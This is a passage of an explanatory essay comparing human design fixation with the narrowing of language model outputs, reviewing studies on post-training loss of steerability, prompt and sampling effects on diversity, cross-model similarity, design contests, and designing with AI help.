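Deng and colleagues also had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then describe the products. This raised its rate to 1.35 new categories per idea. A similar procedure left people's rate almost unchanged, at 1.04. The researchers suggest that people can't overcome fixation just by following instructions. But people were told to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version, not from the other ideas. Someone could do that without adding variety, by turning a dumbbell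 into a yoga mat and a yoga mat into a dumbbell.

### One project or every request

Success with one idea can affect a person's later ideas, even though a designer who gets four stars for a wheat logo has no reason to draw wheat for a dentist. Deng and colleagues summarise a study by Bayus (2013) of a website where the public suggested ideas to the computer company Dell. It found that people whose ideas Dell had used later suggested less diverse ones.

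Narrowing from training can spread much further, because training changes weights that the model uses for every request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) tested how far it spreads in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions where opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, leaving all questions about work and family out of the training.

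The researchers measured a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt mentions no perspective, and its steerability, which is its ability to answer from a particular perspective when told to.

Imitation training moved the models' default answers to the trained side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to take the other side. Both effects spread to questions about work and family, and to answers in the models' own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. The ability to follow those instructions declined later in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, and some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it.

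Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which answer fitted it. They showed the models a description of a perspective and asked which of two answers expressed it. Performance on this test fell at much the same rate as steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. When the researchers briefly retrained Llama-3.1 on these recognition questions, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly on the trained side. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the retraining may have helped partly because it gave the model practice on a very similar task.

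The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real chatbots combine many objectives, so the losses in those models could be much smaller. Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model all produced the effect, so it is not specific to reward. With DPO and reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty meant a greater loss of steerability.

The researchers also propose a way to keep a mix of perspectives during reward training. The developer chooses a target share q(s) for each perspective s, and training penalises departures from it. If p(s) is the share that ordinary reward training would produce, the best policy gives each perspective a share proportional to

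p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would leave two perspectives with 95% and 5%, and the target is half each. With α at 0.5, the shares become 81% and 19%. The relative probabilities of answers within a perspective don't change, so the method would not help if all the answers from one perspective had become alike. Preliminary tests on a Llama model moved the mix closer to its target in two settings.

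### Whether the narrowing wears off

Warning people about fixation has had mixed results. Luchins reduced the Einstellung effect by about 55% with the instruction "don't be blind", but the Cambridge students who were forbidden to copy a bicycle they were shown still had fewer ideas than those who never saw it. Neroni and Crilly (2020) suggest in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* that people accept such warnings in general but don't think the warnings apply to them personally.

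They therefore tried showing people their own fixation. One group solved five puzzles about pouring water between jars, all by the same long method, then a sixth that also had a shorter solution. The researchers then pointed out the shorter solution to this group and asked whether they had noticed it. A second group read a lecture about the same puzzles, and a third did arithmetic. All 109 people then worked through letter mazes, of which the first six had only a long path and the seventh also had a shorter one. On the seventh, 72% of the first group still took the long path, compared with 94% of the lecture group and 92% of the arithmetic group.

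Most people in the first group still fixated, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many solved a final maze where the long path no longer worked. The session lasted about 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. A puzzle with one shortest answer is also a much narrower task than designing a bicycle.

Researchers have also tried short breaks, known as incubation periods. If fixation comes from recently seen ideas staying active in memory, as Smith and colleagues argued, time away should help a designer think of something else. The Scrabble players who kept switching between two boards were more likely to clear a board and start again. This gives the idea some support, but only indirectly, because the players were switching tasks rather than resting.

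A night's sleep may ease a person's fixation, but a model's weights stay the same between requests, so any narrowing built into them lasts until a developer trains the model again. Until then, users can change only the prompt and the sampling settings.

Rewording a prompt can make models' answers much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors about twelve topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. The most effective rewording, which began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' meanings vary.

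The gain in distinct ideas was less clear. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers as before could not be classified. The reworded prompts therefore seem to have reduced the most common idea's share more than they added new ideas.

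Changing the sampling settings has achieved less. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* describes an attempt to match the variety of human metaphors by raising the sampling temperature. The models' variety rose but levelled off below that of every human group. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature went further, but about one word in seven of its output was gibberish.

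Jiang and colleagues tried a different setting, min-p sampling, which uses the model's confidence to adjust how many unlikely words it may choose. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they report that 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. This doesn't show that sampling methods in general must fail, because the weakness may be specific to min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's developers shows no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

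### Many designers and one model

Logo designers who each repeat themselves can still give a client a varied set to choose from if they are stuck on different ideas. If they all used the same chatbot for ideas, they might all start with the same image, such as wheat.

Choosing a different chatbot may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 real requests with many possible answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Those two came from the same company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

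However, the models were far from interchangeable. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that these answers would have come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and from one if the models had nothing in common. The researchers also tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that most of them came from AI.

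Deng and colleagues' fitness study did compare GPT-4o with people. The 99 people's ideas covered 208 combinations of area, need and product type, while GPT-4o's covered 89. GPT-4o also reached 208 when the researchers gave each conversation a different persona, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding", chosen at random from a large collection. With personas based on famous fitness entrepreneurs, it reached only 164, perhaps because the model associates such people with similar ideas.

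However, each persona made its own conversation more repetitive, lowering the rate of new categories from 1.02 to 0.88 per idea. Adding the revision step to the personas raised the rate to 1.07. In samples of 83, the two methods together covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people who had no special instructions.

Other attempts to imitate a varied population have been less successful. In the metaphor experiment, the researchers built personas from the real participants' backgrounds, but the best model recovered only 75% of the variety of people writing without AI. In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that personas made generated images more varied but recovered only part of the variety of comparable groups of people.

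Different measures probably explain some of this disagreement. The metaphor study used embeddings, which Deng and colleagues avoided because people phrase the same idea in many ways while models phrase different ideas similarly. In their data, an embedding measure made the gap between people and GPT-4o look two to three times as large. The personas may matter too, since a retired politician with a cause is a more specific prompt than an age and an education level.

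A company can also make up for some of the similarity by asking AI for more ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated product ideas were more alike than human ones, but that they covered a growing share of the human range as their number rose to 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. Some parts of that range remained hard to reach.

### Open and blind contests

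People can also converge without AI if they see the same examples. Wooten and Ulrich (2015), in *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, ran eight graphic design contests that each lasted a week. Some were blind, so designers saw only their own entries, and the rest were open, so they saw everyone's. The contests attracted 665 entries from 224 designers. Students sorted the entries into groups of similar designs, and target consumers rated their quality.

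Early in the logo contests, entries were more alike when designers could see each other's work (open contests) than when they couldn't (blind contests). Open contests also attracted more designers, and people who entered only once tended to do better when a strong earlier entry was visible. Quality varied more in blind contests, which can help a client who needs only one excellent logo. Designers who entered several times and had strong earlier entries improved more when they couldn't see their rivals' work.

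This is compatible with Gross's finding that a rival's five-star rating made designers more original, because the designers couldn't tell which entry had received it.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) found a similar pattern in a computational biology software contest, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. Competitors tried fewer approaches when they could see solutions during the contest than when the organisers disclosed them only at the end. Performance rose more smoothly with early disclosure, and competitors eventually clustered around the best score.

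De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe a trade-off between higher average quality in open contests and more originality in blind ones. They suggest showing designers AI-generated variants of a successful entry that keep its core idea but change its appearance, so designers learn why it works without copying how it looks.

A shared score might make different people's designs more alike, as a shared example can, but Nath and colleagues didn't report the distances between different people's chair designs.

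### Designing and writing with AI

When designers use AI, a model's narrow output can become the example they fixate on. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone saw an example with 14 distinctive features. For the next 20 minutes, a third could use the image generator Midjourney, a third could use Google's image search, and a third had no help.

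The researchers estimated that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features when people had no help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased copying is strong, but the difference between Midjourney and image search is too small to show that AI images led to more copying than other pictures. People with Midjourney also produced fewer kinds of character on average, partly because they made fewer sketches, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. The researchers noticed that some people stopped copying the example but copied Midjourney's images instead.

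In another early experiment, as Choi and colleagues summarise it, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's ideas more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an even larger effect in a reanalysis of a toy-design experiment. Only 6% of the ideas that people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those they produced without it. The reanalysis counted ideas as overlapping when their meanings scored as similar, so ChatGPT's uniform phrasing may have exaggerated the difference.

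More recent studies suggest that the loss depends on how people use the AI. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an exploratory analysis in which people's ideas became less varied when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not in a question-based mode.

In the metaphor experiment, one group received metaphors from an AI and another used the AI only to help explain their own, which separated having ideas from expressing them. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the others written under the same conditions, so lower numbers mean more variety.

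| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Helped explain people's own metaphors | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The small differences between the first and last rows could be chance. But *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* reports that when each metaphor was measured together with its explanation, the last group's texts were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. People in the last group kept their own ideas but explained them more uniformly.

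Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI suggestions, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage, but a direct test of whether the AI had reduced it was inconclusive. Non-native speakers could also choose to work with the AI in their own language and have it translate the result into English. The 84 who chose this wrote the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI, though they may have differed from the others to begin with.
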